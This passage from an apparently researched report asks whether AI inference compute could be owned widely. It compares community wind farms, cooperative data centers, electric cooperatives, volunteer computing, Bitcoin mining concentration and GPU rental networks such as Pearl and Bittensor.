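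Each of these households receives the value of the electricity that 5 kilowatts of the plant's capacity produces. If each kilowatt produces 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the power sells for 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bonus is €600 a year. The household invests nothing and receives nearly three times what the average Middelgrunden partner gets, but few people live that close to a turbine.

Local politicians seem to like the new system. In Energistyrelsen's *Evaluering af VE-ordningerne*, which covers 55 projects, several politicians describe the bonus and the related payments as a safety net for neighbors. ClimateXChange's *Renewable energy technologies and community benefits* (2025) found too little evidence to tell whether compulsory payments to communities, as in Denmark and Ireland, work better than voluntary ones.

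### When professional developers became "citizens"

German citizens owned about half of the country's onshore wind capacity in 2012, when wind farms still received feed-in tariffs. In 2017 Germany replaced the tariff for larger wind farms with auctions, won by the developers who accept the lowest price for their power. A big developer can spread the cost of a failed bid over dozens of projects, while a village cooperative may have only one.

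Parliament therefore gave special terms to "citizen energy companies", which needed at least ten private individuals as members. Residents of the district had to hold most of the votes, and nobody could hold more than 10%. In return, the company could bid before it had a building permit and take four and a half years to build, two years longer than other bidders. It also received the highest winning price, even if it had bid less.

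Companies that qualified won more than 90% of the capacity in each of the three 2017 auctions, but professional developers had set up many of these companies. A developer could find ten local people, such as its own employees or the landowners, and then provide the planning, finance and management under contract. Citing research on these auctions, Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues warn that large, distant investors can meet the definition of a "citizen project". The extra time was especially valuable because a company could bid a price that would be profitable only with cheaper turbines not yet on the market. From 2018, parliament required everyone to have a permit before bidding. The winners of the 2017 auctions never built many of their projects.

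A law that favored community inference centers would encourage the same trick. Suppose a center takes in $100,000 a year and pays $95,000 of it to a computing company for leased GPUs, software and management. Ten residents may own the center and hold all the votes, but they share at most $5,000. The law would have to limit such contracts as well as specify who may be a member.

Besides auctions, citizens' energy projects in Europe faced the loss of feed-in tariffs and other incentives, which Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung (2020) blames for a sharp slowdown in new cooperatives.

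### Scotland's 34-fold difference

Scotland has both community-owned wind farms and private ones that make voluntary payments to local people. Aquatera's *A comparison of the financial benefits arising from private and community owned wind farms* (2021) measures how much money each kind gives its community.

A Scottish community usually owns its turbine through a charity that owns a trading company. The company sells the power, pays its costs and loans, keeps a reserve and donates the rest to the charity. Aquatera, a consulting firm, took these donations from the published accounts, averaged them over several years and divided them by the turbine's capacity. The eight community wind farms in its final comparison donated about £170,000 per megawatt a year, ranging from £76,740 at Ore Brae to £299,060 on the island of Westray. The recommended payment from private wind farms is £5,000 per megawatt,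 so the community farms donated about 34 times as much.

However, the £5,000 is a gift from an owner, while the £170,000 is what the owner has left after costs. A fairer comparison would use the profits of private wind farms. Aquatera's figures allow a rough estimate for two of them, because local groups hold small stakes in each. At Allt Dearg, a one-twelfth stake brings in £91,000 a year, so if the other shares earn as much, the whole wind farm pays its owners about £107,000 per megawatt. At Spurness, a 10% stake brings in £57,425, which implies about £57,000 per megawatt on the same assumption. Private wind farms therefore also make a lot of money, but most of it leaves the area.

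Community turbines had some advantages that new projects would lack. Seven of the eight received the British feed-in tariff, and Tiree's had a lottery grant that reduced its debt. Aquatera did not adjust for subsidies, financing or size, and the eight sites together have less than 7 megawatts. It also left out communities that spent money on planning a turbine and never got one. Aquatera's client was a community trust with its own wind farm, Beinn Ghrideag, which at 9 megawatts is the largest of its kind in the UK. One of the trust's directors writes in Scottish Left Review's *A New Generation of Community Wind-Wealth* that the wind farm has returned £10 million in a decade, or about £111,000 per megawatt a year. That is well below Aquatera's average but 22 times the private standard.

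In Shetland, the community-owned Garth Wind Farm can provide about as much local money as the Viking wind farm pays into its community fund, although Viking is a hundred times larger, according to the Just Transition Commission's *Shetland Community Benefit and the Energy Transition* (2024).

The Westray turbine's average annual donation of £271,870 comes to £453 for each of the island's roughly 600 residents. The local trust spends the money on grants and loans, for things such as school laptops, driving lessons and the repair of a fishing boat, instead of paying it out as cash. It also saves some for when the turbine wears out, and in 2019 it gave each household £150 toward fuel. Unlike Middelgrunden, the trust helps residents who had no money to invest, so it is the better model for people who have lost wages.

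### How German banks shared their data centers

The closest precedent for a community inference center is GAD eG, a cooperative that ran data centers for German cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015. Its members were local banks owned by their customers. Computers were far too expensive for a small-town bank in the 1960s, but the banks could afford them together. By 2010, GAD served about 450 banks in northwestern Germany.

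GAD's members gained mainly as customers. Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen (2005) reported from a debate among the banks that GAD cut its prices when it saved money by merging with other data centers. But bankers in the same debate complained that GAD and Fiducia, its counterpart for the south and east, were developing separate software systems for the same kind of bank, so cooperative banks were in effect paying twice for similar work.

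According to Heineberg's 2019 account of the company, merger talks began in 2006 and failed twice, the second time in July 2012, after the antitrust authority had already approved the deal. Both supervisory boards finally agreed in October 2014, GAD's members voted in favor, and in 2015 the two became a stock company, Fiducia & GAD IT AG. Its chief executive, Bruns (2015), expected savings of at least €100 million a year from 2020. That would be at least €114,000 a year for each of the 878 banks the company served in 2018. Combining the systems was expensive at first, and profit fell from €31.1 million in 2017 to €6.5 million in 2018, partly because the company compensated banks that had switched software.

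Merk (2026) argues in *Cooperative Data Centers* that data center cooperatives arise when members save money, share risks and trust cooperatives in general. Legal or financial advantages also help. As costs rise and the industry consolidates, a cooperative may move toward demutualization, which replaces member ownership with ordinary shares. Merk concludes that cooperative AI infrastructure can work, but only with stable financing, concrete benefits for members and governance that copes with growth.

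After GAD demutualized, cooperative banks still owned most of the data center business through regional holding companies, which belong mostly to them. The 2019 accounts of Fiducia & GAD show that these companies owned more than 90% of the shares, while private banks owned 0.33%. The cooperative banks lost the cooperative form but got a larger operation with lower expected costs.

GAD therefore shows that customers can own data centers together for 52 years, even in an industry with strict data rules. It is much weaker evidence for a proposal in the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers* that people who live next to a data center own it and share its profits, as they would with a wind farm. GAD's members were guaranteed customers, while a neighborhood data center would have to find most of its customers elsewhere.

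Today's community data centers are small. *A Future Vision of Data Centres* (Rice, 2025) gives the example of Nubo, a Belgian cooperative that offers email and cloud storage on its own servers. Anyone who buys a service becomes a member and can take part in decisions. Nubo uses its profits for social purposes, so members don't earn income from it.

### Electric cooperatives in America and Germany

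In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private utilities expected to lose money on long lines to scattered customers. The federal government began lending to cooperatives that farmers formed to build the lines themselves. From 1944 it charged 2% interest and allowed 35 years for repayment. On these terms, a $1 million loan costs $40,000 a year, compared with $86,000 at 8%.

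About 900 of these cooperatives still exist, and they serve some 42 million people. In most states, each has the exclusive right to supply its territory. They pay no federal income tax as long as at least 85% of their income comes from members. A company that wants to buy one usually has to win a vote of the members, often by a large majority, and may need the consent of the cooperative's lenders.

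Germany had even more electricity cooperatives, but nearly all are gone. *The Rise and Fall of Electricity Distribution Cooperatives in Germany* (Holstenkamp, 2015) counts more than 6,000 around 1930 and 45 today. Economics explains only part of the decline. Only about 1,000 of the cooperatives were in what became West Germany. Most of the others were in regions that came under communist rule after 1945, and East Germany dissolved its cooperatives. But about 95% of those in the West disappeared too.

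Many of the western cooperatives owned power lines but no power plants. Around Hof in Bavaria, they could buy electricity only from the regional grid company, which set the price and seems to have used that control to take them over. In Herrenberg, one of the larger towns refused to renew its contract, so the cooperative sold its assets to a state utility. A 1934 law also let the authorities close cooperatives that had too little money. After Germany opened its electricity market to competition in 1998, another wave of cooperatives closed because they were too small. Two-thirds of the survivors are in Bavaria. Some have fewer than 100 members, and many keep costs down by working with neighboring utilities or paying other companies to maintain their lines.

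Danish heating cooperatives have done much better. District heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant into homes, supplied 64% of Danish households in 2016. Of the 407 companies that ran these systems, 341 were consumer cooperatives and 47 belonged to municipalities. Gorroño-Albizu and colleagues attribute their stability to a law that forbids heating companies to make a profit. Investors therefore have no reason to buy one, and customers have good reason to keep theirs because any savings reduce their bills.

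### Would a community inference center last?

Four conditions seem to have mattered most. The American electric cooperatives and the Danish heating cooperatives, which have lasted best, had all four. GAD largely had them too, but its members voted for the merger to cut costs.

| Cooperatives | Cheap credit | Captive market | Members use the service | Protection from sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
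| US rural electric | Federal loans | Exclusive territory | Yes | Member vote | About 900 remain |
| German electricity | Some public loans and guarantees | Until a town ended the contract or the market opened | Yes | Weak | 45 remain |
| Danish district heating | Municipal guarantees | Only one network of pipes | Yes | Ban on profit | 341 in 2016 |
| Danish wind | Early grants | Guaranteed sales while support lasted | No, the grid buys the power | Weak | Smaller market share |
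| GAD | Members were banks | Changing bank software is hard | Yes | Member vote | Stock company since 2015 |

Cheap credit would help an inference center much less than it helped American farmers, because GPUs wear out or become outdated quickly. A cooperative that borrows $1 million for machines and repays it over four years pays $302,000 a year at 8% interest and $263,000 at 2%. The lower rate cuts the annual payment by 13%, whereas it would cut the payment on a 35-year loan by 53%. Cheap credit would be more useful for the building and the power connection, which can outlast several generations of chips.

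Unlike an electric cooperative, the center could not have a captive market. Customers can buy tokens over the internet from anywhere, and no government is likely to give a village cooperative the sole right to sell them. Members could instead promise to buy from the center for several years, but they would risk overpaying. If a household agreed to pay $240 a year for AI of a certain quality, and the market price of that quality fell 13-fold in a year, as it has recently, the household could then buy the same quality elsewhere for about $18 a year. Members would want to leave, and the center would have to cut its prices or buy better machines.

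Households may not use enough AI to keep the GPUs in constant use, either. At a hyperscaler's prices, the 16 GPUs in an XFRA node cost about $95,000 a year to own, so 400 households paying $20 a month would just cover that, with nothing left for staff. But if the GPUs performed as well as the four that Feng and colleagues tested with a small model, the node could produce about 2.5 billion tokens a day. Each household would have to use more than 6 million tokens a day, or nearly 5 million words, to consume them all. Like Danish wind cooperatives, the center would have to sell most of its capacity to outsiders at the market price, but it would not have a guaranteed buyer as they do.

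A cooperative of hospitals, town halls and small firms would be more promising. They use more AI than a household does, and some have private records they would rather not send to a distant company. Such a cooperative would resemble GAD and might well last. The savings would go to the hospitals and firms, though, and the translator would benefit only as a patient or a taxpayer.

A local trust on the Scottish model could distribute money more widely if it found outside customers. In the earlier good case, a privately owned node made a profit of $72,196 before tax, which would be $120 per resident in a town with Westray's population. The bad case would mean a loss of $182 per resident, and the trust would first need to raise $300,000. Westray's turbine provides nearly four times as much per resident, in pounds, as the node would in dollars in a good year, and its feed-in tariff protects it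 from falling market prices.

Members could protect the center from a sale by requiring a large majority to approve it or by committing the proceeds to charity. Buyers might want the site even if its chips were worthless, because large data centers wait years for a power connection. But these rules wouldn't pay for new equipment. A German electricity cooperative in Hittfeld, near Hamburg, sold its assets in 1949 after 40 years of supplying power because it would have had to invest in switching from direct to alternating current. An inference center with $1 million of GPUs would have to set aside $250,000 a year to replace them every four years, before it paid its members anything.

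## What happened when people lent or rented out their own computers?

A cooperative can pool computers its members already own instead of buying GPUs. People have shared home computers over the internet since the 1990s, at first for free and later for money. Volunteers built networks more powerful than large supercomputers and paid for the electricity themselves. Bitcoin began paying people to run computers in 2009, but by the end of 2020 about 55 to 60 miners controlled half of its computing power. On a GPU rental market in 2026, the owner of a cheap card could keep roughly $340 a year after paying for electricity in ordinary conditions, and nearly three times that during a cryptocurrency boom.

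### How volunteers shared one calculation

The University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. The project's server cut the recordings into short pieces and sent each volunteer's computer one piece to analyze. The pieces could be analyzed independently, so a slow computer didn't hold up the others.

Folding@home, which began at Stanford in 2000, simulates how proteins move. A single simulation is hard to divide among computers because each moment depends on the one before, so the project runs thousands of short simulations from different starting points and combines the results statistically.

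Most later projects used BOINC, free software that lets any scientist set up a volunteer network. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes how it works. The volunteer's computer requests a job from a project's server, downloads the program and data, and runs the job at the lowest priority so the owner doesn't notice. It then uploads the result and requests more work. Desktop computers are available only about 60% of the time, so BOINC suits work where finishing many jobs matters more than finishing any one quickly.

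Home computers also make mistakes, and some volunteers fake results. BOINC's basic check sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if their results match. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Running every job twice halves the network's capacity, so BOINC tracks how many correct answers in a row each computer has returned and checks it less often as that number grows. Correct results can also differ slightly because different chips round numbers differently. Some projects accept small differences, and others send both copies of a job to the same type of computer.

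Volunteers received points and a place on a leaderboard. Some people cheated even for those rewards. BOINC awards points only for results that pass the check.

### Who paid for the free computing?

Around 2004, SETI@home ran on about a million computers and reached 60 teraFLOPS (60 trillion operations per second), according to *HEP@Home*, while a large supercomputer reached about 12. By the end of 2018, Anderson counted 700,000 active devices across some 30 projects, totaling 93,000 teraFLOPS. Fewer machines provided about 1,550 times as much computing power because computers had become much faster. But those 700,000 devices were less than 0.04% of the world's desktops and laptops.

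The largest surge in volunteered computing came in 2020, when Folding@home began to study the coronavirus. It grew from roughly 30,000 active devices to over a million, and in April it reached about 2.4 million teraFLOPS, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At first so many people joined that the servers ran out of jobs to send them. Most of the extra capacity was gone within about two years. SETI@home stopped sending out work in March 2020, having analyzed as much data as it needed for the time being.

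Contributions were very unequal, largely because of GPUs. The average device in Anderson's figures had a main processor capable of 16.5 billion operations per second. Even if all 700,000 devices had run at full speed all day, their main processors would have supplied only 12% of the total, so GPUs must have supplied nearly all the rest. A volunteer with an average processor and no GPU contributed at most an eighth as much as the average device.

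Anderson estimates that scientists pay about $100,000 a year for one petaFLOPS of volunteer computing, while the same capacity from Amazon would cost $42 million. That comparison exaggerates the saving because the Amazon machines in it have no GPUs, and it leaves out what the volunteers pay. One petaFLOPS took about 7,500 devices. If each drew 150 watts for 60% of the year, the volunteers' electricity would cost about $1 million at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten times what the scientists paid. The total of about $1.1 million would still be far below Amazon's price, mainly because the volunteers had already bought the hardware.

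Companies soon tried to sell this kind of computing. In Continuum Hypothesis' *A brief history of BOINC*, Anderson recalls joining one of them, United Devices, which planned to make money from a volunteer network and let SETI@home use it for free. He left after about a year, in a dispute over the software, and then started BOINC. In *Wholesale Computation*, Wallich (2000) had already asked whether such companies had any buyers.

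### AI Horde and co/core

In AI Horde, which started in 2022, each volunteer runs a complete image or language model on their own GPU, whereas Petals split one model among many homes. Volunteers earn points, called kudos, for the requests they process, and people with more kudos have their own requests processed sooner. People without a GPU can also use the service, though they may wait longer. The rules forbid selling kudos for money, so a volunteer's only material reward is faster service.

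The cooperative co/core lets members run AI models for one another. It grew out of CoCore, a side project by the developer Devin Gaffney that let friends lend each other spare computing power in exchange for a discount on their cloud bills (Silicon Florist (2024)). Its main rule is "one unit in, one unit out", and it promises a shared pot that goes back to members (Belshaw, *An AI (compute) cooperative*). When Belshaw wrote, it worked only on Macs. Each job leaves a signed public record in an open format, so people who dislike the rule can set up another exchange with their own prices.

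Suppose the translator from the earlier example joins. Her computer handles other members' requests at night, and she uses theirs when she has a rush of work. If she would otherwise spend $20 a month on AI, she saves at most $240 a year. The rule partly protects her from falling prices, because each unit she supplies still entitles her to one unit in return. But she can't pay her rent in units, and any she doesn't need are of little use to her. The members as a group receive money only if outsiders pay in.

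### Why Bitcoin mining left the home

Bitcoin miners keep a shared record of payments, and every ten minutes or so one of them wins the right to add a new batch, called a block. To win, a computer runs a formula called a hash function again and again with slightly different inputs until an output is small enough. The winner receives new bitcoins and the users' fees. The software makes the puzzle harder when more computers join, so a miner's expected income is

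$$\text{income} = \frac{h}{H}\,R$$

where $h$ is the miner's hash rate (guesses per second), $H$ is everyone's combined hash rate and $R$ is the total reward. If everyone doubles their hash rate, they all earn the same as before and pay more for electricity.

At first, people could mine cryptocurrency with an ordinary computer. Miners then moved to GPUs and, from 2013, to ASICs, chips that only compute the formula used in mining. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) write in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* that these chips made mining largely unprofitable for individuals with home computers.

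A household could buy an ASIC too. A typical recent machine makes about 200 trillion guesses per second and draws 3.5 kilowatts. The figures in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* imply a worldwide total of about a billion trillion guesses per second in mid-2026. At that total, a household with one machine would find a block every 96 years on average. To avoid the wait, miners join pools, which combine members' machines and divide the rewards according to each member's work.

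Mining pools make income steadier but don't raise the average. By late November 2026, miners working outside the big pools had found 41 blocks that year, or about one in every 1,170. Those blocks were worth $7.66 million, about $187,000 each (EconoTimes, *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026*, 2026). At that value per block, the household's machine would bring in roughly $1,940 a year and use $5,200 of electricity at the residential price. Ignoring the cost of the machine, it would break even only if electricity cost 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour or less, and industrial miners move to places where power is that cheap.

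The gaming computer from the earlier example earns 96 cents per kilowatt-hour running AI, about 15 times as much as the Bitcoin machine, so a household can pay residential electricity prices and still earn more than the power costs. Total spending on AI can also grow when people offer more of it, whereas Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins.

### Who owns the mining machines?

The five largest pools had 81% of Bitcoin's hash rate in mid-2026, according to Hashrate Index. b10c (2025) calculated in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that six pools mined more than 95% of blocks, counting smaller pools that seemed to work through AntPool, one of the largest. In October 2026, Brooks (2026) warned in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* that Binance's decision to close its pool would push more miners toward the largest pools. The effect is probably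 small, because Binance's pool had less than 1% of the hash rate.

But a pool can consist of thousands of separate owners who are free to leave. Cong, He and Li argue in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* that large pools tend to charge higher fees and grow more slowly, and that miners spread their machines across several pools. Big pools could therefore coexist with many small miners.

*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022) used mining pools' payouts to measure each miner's share of the machines. Every Bitcoin payment is public, although the accounts have no names. Makarov and Schoar identified the payments made by 16 of the 20 largest pools and traced the coins to the miners who received them, writing a separate program for each pool's way of dividing rewards. They treated accounts that jointly paid for a single transaction as one miner.

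The top 10% of miners controlled 90% of capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, controlled close to half. These shares had changed little in five years. Actual concentration was probably higher, because about half of the capacity belonged to miners who were paid through exchanges, and Makarov and Schoar had to count each of those accounts as a separate miner. Many machines were also in the same places. When the Chinese authorities cut power in the Xinjiang region for a weekend in April 2021, worldwide capacity fell by more than 35%.

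The number of miners needed to make up half of all mining capacity rose to 250 at the start of 2018, after a sharp increase in Bitcoin's price. By the end of 2020 it had fallen below 50 again, or to between 55 and 60 after allowing for untraced payouts. Small miners joined when the price was high and left when it dropped, while the large ones stayed. Households that buy GPUs during the current shortage could easily repeat this pattern.

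Newer figures suggest similar concentration among companies. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* surveyed 49 mining firms that together had 48% of the hash rate. By August 2025, publicly traded companies were mining over 32% of all new bitcoin, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). Their shareholders may number in the hundreds of thousands, so ordinary people can still own part of the mining industry by buying shares instead of running their own machines.

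Some of these firms are now moving into AI. In preliminary results from a new Cambridge survey, about 10% of miners already used some of their power for AI, and more than 40% of the others were definitely considering it (TheEnergyMag, *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, 2026). A household selling AI computing may compete with the companies that replaced home miners.

### How much can a small cost difference matter?

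Capponi and Alsabah (2019), in *Pitfalls of Bitcoin’s Proof-of-Work*, tried to explain the concentration with a model in which firms compete for a fixed reward. From their solution, if $n$ firms are mining, firm $i$ gets the share

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{c_i}{\bar{c}}$$

where $c_i$ is its cost per guess and $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of the active firms. With ten firms, one with average costs gets 10% of the reward. A firm whose costs are 5% below average gets 14.5%, and one whose costs are 5% above average gets 5.5%. At 11.1% above average, the share reaches zero and the firm gives up. With 20 firms, this happens at just 5.3%.

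In the model, firms also spend money on research to lower their costs. Firms that already have low costs mine more, so they gain more from research, spend more on it, and pull further ahead. Capponi and Alsabah concluded that Bitcoin's design drives mining toward a few large firms.

Two years later, they and Ólafsson largely reversed this conclusion. In the revised model, miners buy their machines from manufacturers instead of developing them, and each miner has access to only a limited amount of cheap power, so the miners with the lowest costs can't take over the whole market. New hardware helps miners with old, inefficient machines most, so smaller firms can catch up. The published version of *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* adds that investment spreads mining out unless large miners can get new hardware on much better terms.

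Concentration in Makarov and Schoar's data was very high but neither rose nor fell steadily, so the data don't fully support either version. For AI, the exception is likely to matter, because hyperscalers pay less for chips and can get some that households can hardly buy. Even the revised model leaves out owners whose costs exceed what the work pays, as happened with home computers in Bitcoin mining.

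### How does a market match, check and pay for a job?

On Vast.ai, owners list their machines at an hourly price and customers choose among them. On Akash, customers describe what they need and suppliers bid for the job. Salad runs jobs on gaming computers through an app, while Render specializes in 3D graphics. *Are you a DePIN?* (2025) uses Akash as its example of a computing market that also rewards suppliers with its own cryptocurrency, AKT. *DeServe* (2025) notes that platforms such as io.net, where individuals can offer their GPUs, usually charge less than cloud companies. The lower prices attract customers but reduce what owners earn per hour.

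A customer who rents a whole machine can see what it is doing. A stranger who sells finished answers is harder to trust, because they could use a smaller, cheaper model and keep the difference. Running every job twice to check the answers, as BOINC does, would double the price.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose checking only a few jobs and making the penalty large. The owner states a price and the models the machine can run. A gateway, which is the program that assigns work, matches it with a customer's request and signs a record of the model, the price and the deadline. After the owner delivers the answer, a public random number decides whether an auditor will run the job again. The owner has to wait seven days for payment and loses everything still pending if the audit shows cheating. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

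$$p\,d\,E \ge g$$

where $p$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ is the chance that an audit catches a cheat, $E$ is the pending pay and $g$ is what the owner gains by cheating once.

An owner who does 2,000 jobs a day might have 14,000 payments pending, while cheating on one job can save at most about one payment. If an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, checking one job in 12,600 is enough to remove the gain from cheating. New owners have no pending pay to lose, so the gateway checks their first jobs much more often. They need almost no deposit, so a household with a GPU could join even if it had no savings.

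The weak point is that an honest owner can fail an audit. Two different GPUs can give slightly different answers from the same model, as BOINC found with rounding. If an audit wrongly fails 1% of honest answers, the owner in this example loses a week's pay about once every 630 days, or 1.1% of income. At 10%, the owner would lose a week's pay every two months. Lin and Zhang haven't measured the real error rate. They sent 31 test requests to BeeNet, an existing network with similar rules, and the 16 answers they compared for exact repeatability were identical for each model. But all the requests went to the same type of GPU, where answers are most likely to match.

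### Pearl: tokens without customers

Some networks, including Bitcoin, pay owners whether or not anybody has ordered the work. Bitcoin miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, and only about 1% of it came from users' fees (The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025)). Nearly all the rest was newly created bitcoin, which has value because investors are willing to buy it.

Pearl, a newer cryptocurrency, pays GPU owners in its PRL token for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what an AI model does. Its promoters said these multiplications would also serve AI customers. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, tested this by writing a program that multiplied random numbers, and a Pearl mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Pearl checks that a multiplication is correct, but not that anyone needed it. Basu also found no trace of AI software in the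 most popular mining program.

Basu estimates that the network had the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs in mid-2026 and says it did no useful AI work. The second claim goes slightly beyond the evidence, which comes from one mining program and a pool with about a fifth of the network's computing power. But few owners had a reason to do AI work alongside mining, because it would have slowed their mining by an estimated 10% to 30%.

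By Basu's figures, Pearl's owners earned $1.63 million a day in new tokens, against costs of $1.54 million. The price of the token, PRL, rose from 30 cents to $1.70 and then fell to 61 cents within ten days in May. An owner who counted on income at the May 28 peak price would have lost almost two-thirds of it by May 31.

Pearl also affected owners who had never heard of it. In the two weeks after the mining program came out, prices for cheap GPUs on Vast.ai rose 38%, and utilization rose from 57% to 94%. Prices for data center GPUs, which few people used for Pearl, rose 15% over the same period, so Basu attributes the other 23 percentage points of the increase to Pearl. He estimates that this cost customers $600,000 a year. Much of that money went to the owners of the roughly 2,000 machines, at about $300 per machine, so it was not all a deadweight loss (a loss that benefits nobody), as Basu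 calls it.

### What a GPU at home can earn

The table shows what someone who already owns a card might keep in a year. The calculation subtracts 20% from Vast.ai rents for the platform's share. It assumes that the card on Vast.ai draws 300 watts, the other cards draw 350 watts, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The last column still includes money that would go to hardware, internet, repairs and tax.

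| Use of the card | Paid hours | Received | Electricity | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap GPU on Vast.ai before Pearl, 15 cents an hour | 4,993 | $599 | $255 | $344 |
| The same GPU during the Pearl boom, 21 cents an hour | 8,234 | $1,383 | $420 | $963 |
| RTX 3090 mining Pearl, PRL at 76 cents | 8,760 | $1,731 | $521 | $1,210 |
| BeeNet, one request at a time | 4,993 | $101 | $297 | −$196 |
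| BeeNet, many requests together | 4,993 | $1,611 | $297 | $1,314 |

The first row is the most realistic for an ordinary year, because its price and utilization reflect a market with paying customers and no mining boom. The $8,000 gaming computer from the earlier example needs 51% utilization to break even. If it were busy 57% of the time, like the cheap GPUs on Vast.ai, it would make about $240 a year before tax.

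The Pearl figure is probably too high. Basu calculated that an RTX 3090 earns 0.26 PRL an hour. But when he rented several for a total of $5.70 and mined for eight hours, he received only 1.25 PRL, worth 95 cents. His calculated rate would have given him at least four times as much, though some of the payment may still have been pending.

The BeeNet rows use Lin and Zhang's figures of 5.6 cents per million tokens for the owner, 100 tokens per second for single requests and 1,600 for a large batch. Paid hours are set to match the first row. Batching accounts for the whole difference between a loss and a profit, but an owner can't arrange it alone because it depends on how many requests the gateway sends to one machine at once. BeeNet pays in its own credits, which Lin and Zhang value at a tenth of a cent each, though they acknowledge that the credits' real value depends on what owners can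 do with them.

More such networks keep opening. FAR Labs has invited people to register gaming GPUs for paid inference, and hopes to draw on an estimated 3 billion idle GPUs worldwide (HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*). If even a small fraction of these joined, keeping them 57% busy would take far more customers than today's networks have.

### Who gets the rewards on Bittensor?

Bittensor, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks for AI, has markets called subnets for tasks such as running language models or generating images. In each subnet, "miners" do the AI work and "validators" score it. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), 41% of each subnet's new tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Miners have to pay for GPUs and electricity out of their share.

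Bittensor also has little room for households. In March 2026, it had 128 subnets with at most 256 participants each, or 32,768 places for miners and validators combined.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, used daily records of 121,567 accounts from March 2023 to February 2025 to compare each account's stake (the tokens it had locked up in the network) with its earnings. In the typical subnet, the top 1% of accounts held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. Miners' rewards correlated fairly strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). They correlated only weakly with the scores validators gave their work (0.1 to 0.3), so someone with a good GPU and no tokens was at a disadvantage.

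Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralized AI, and may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their stake figures could overstate how concentrated token ownership is, because small investors can lend their stake to a validator's account, or understate it, because one person can have many accounts. Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets in February 2025, just after the data end, so the pattern may have changed.

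### Could crypto networks deliver universal basic compute?

Mark Rydon, a co-founder of Aethir, thinks networks like these could make universal basic compute possible. Aethir runs such a network and offers a device called Aethir Edge that lets people contribute GPU power from home. In *Why ‘Universal Basic Compute’ Is a Solution to Economic Inequality*, Rydon (2024) argues that Altman's idea needs a worldwide system that can deliver computing to billions of people. Rydon thinks the big cloud companies are unlikely to build it because they profit from scarcity. He argues that a network linking individuals' idle GPUs doesn't need those companies' permission and could add so much supply that computing would no longer be scarce.

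Rydon is right that people can assemble a large network without asking anyone's permission. Bitcoin, Folding@home and Pearl all did it, and Pearl took only weeks. But these networks reward people who supply machines, while universal basic compute would give a share to everyone, including people who own no machines. Rydon doesn't explain who would pay the owners for the computing hours that other people receive.

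The amounts are also small so far. If Pearl's 320,000 GPUs ran around the clock for the whole world, each of 8 billion people would get 21 minutes of GPU time a year, worth about 7 cents at Basu's rental price. Rydon could point to a much larger potential supply, since FAR Labs' 3 billion GPUs would provide nine hours a day per person. Many of those GPUs are too small to run a useful model, though. And if computing stopped being scarce, nine hours of it would be very useful to people who want to use AI, but it would sell for too little to be a good replacement for a wage.

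Aethir's history shows how hard it is to rely on household machines. In a CoinDesk interview reprinted by cryptonewz (2025), Rydon said the company began by offering idle data-center GPUs to cloud gaming services, then turned to AI because AI customers "will pay a lot more than gamers". Those customers wanted an "enterprise-capable" cloud. A government could still buy hours on a network such as Aethir and give them to citizens, but it would need tax money and could buy the same hours directly from a data center.

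## Would spread-out ownership stay spread out?

Ownership would probably not stay spread out if people were free to sell. Suppose 100 households start with equal stakes in inference compute. Ten of them earn 8% a year and buy more, while the other 90 earn 3%, and 5% of those sell out each year. After 20 years, the ten own 80%. A ban on sales would hold the ten households' share to 22%, but a household in trouble couldn't turn its stake into money. The Czech, Russian and American governments have each given property to millions of people at little or no cost, and in all three countries far fewer people ended up controlling much of it.

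### Who owns the chips now?

CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that five companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and their share was 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one into an equivalent number of H100s, based on its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Some of the purchases are estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports, so the share is not precise to the percentage point. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a slightly lower share of about two-thirds, up from about 60%.

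Google has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together have just over 5%. These figures show who owns the chips, but other companies often use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use and counts them as the cloud companies' property. Outside investors also own part of some data centers that the estimates assign to a technology company.

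Households would have to buy a lot of machines to change these shares. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, households would need to add 2.5 million to bring the five companies' share back down to 63%. An RTX 5090 gaming card counts as about 0.42 of an H100 by the same measure, so this would take about 6 million gaming computers, costing $48 billion at $8,000 each. The five companies would also have to stop buying chips in the meantime.

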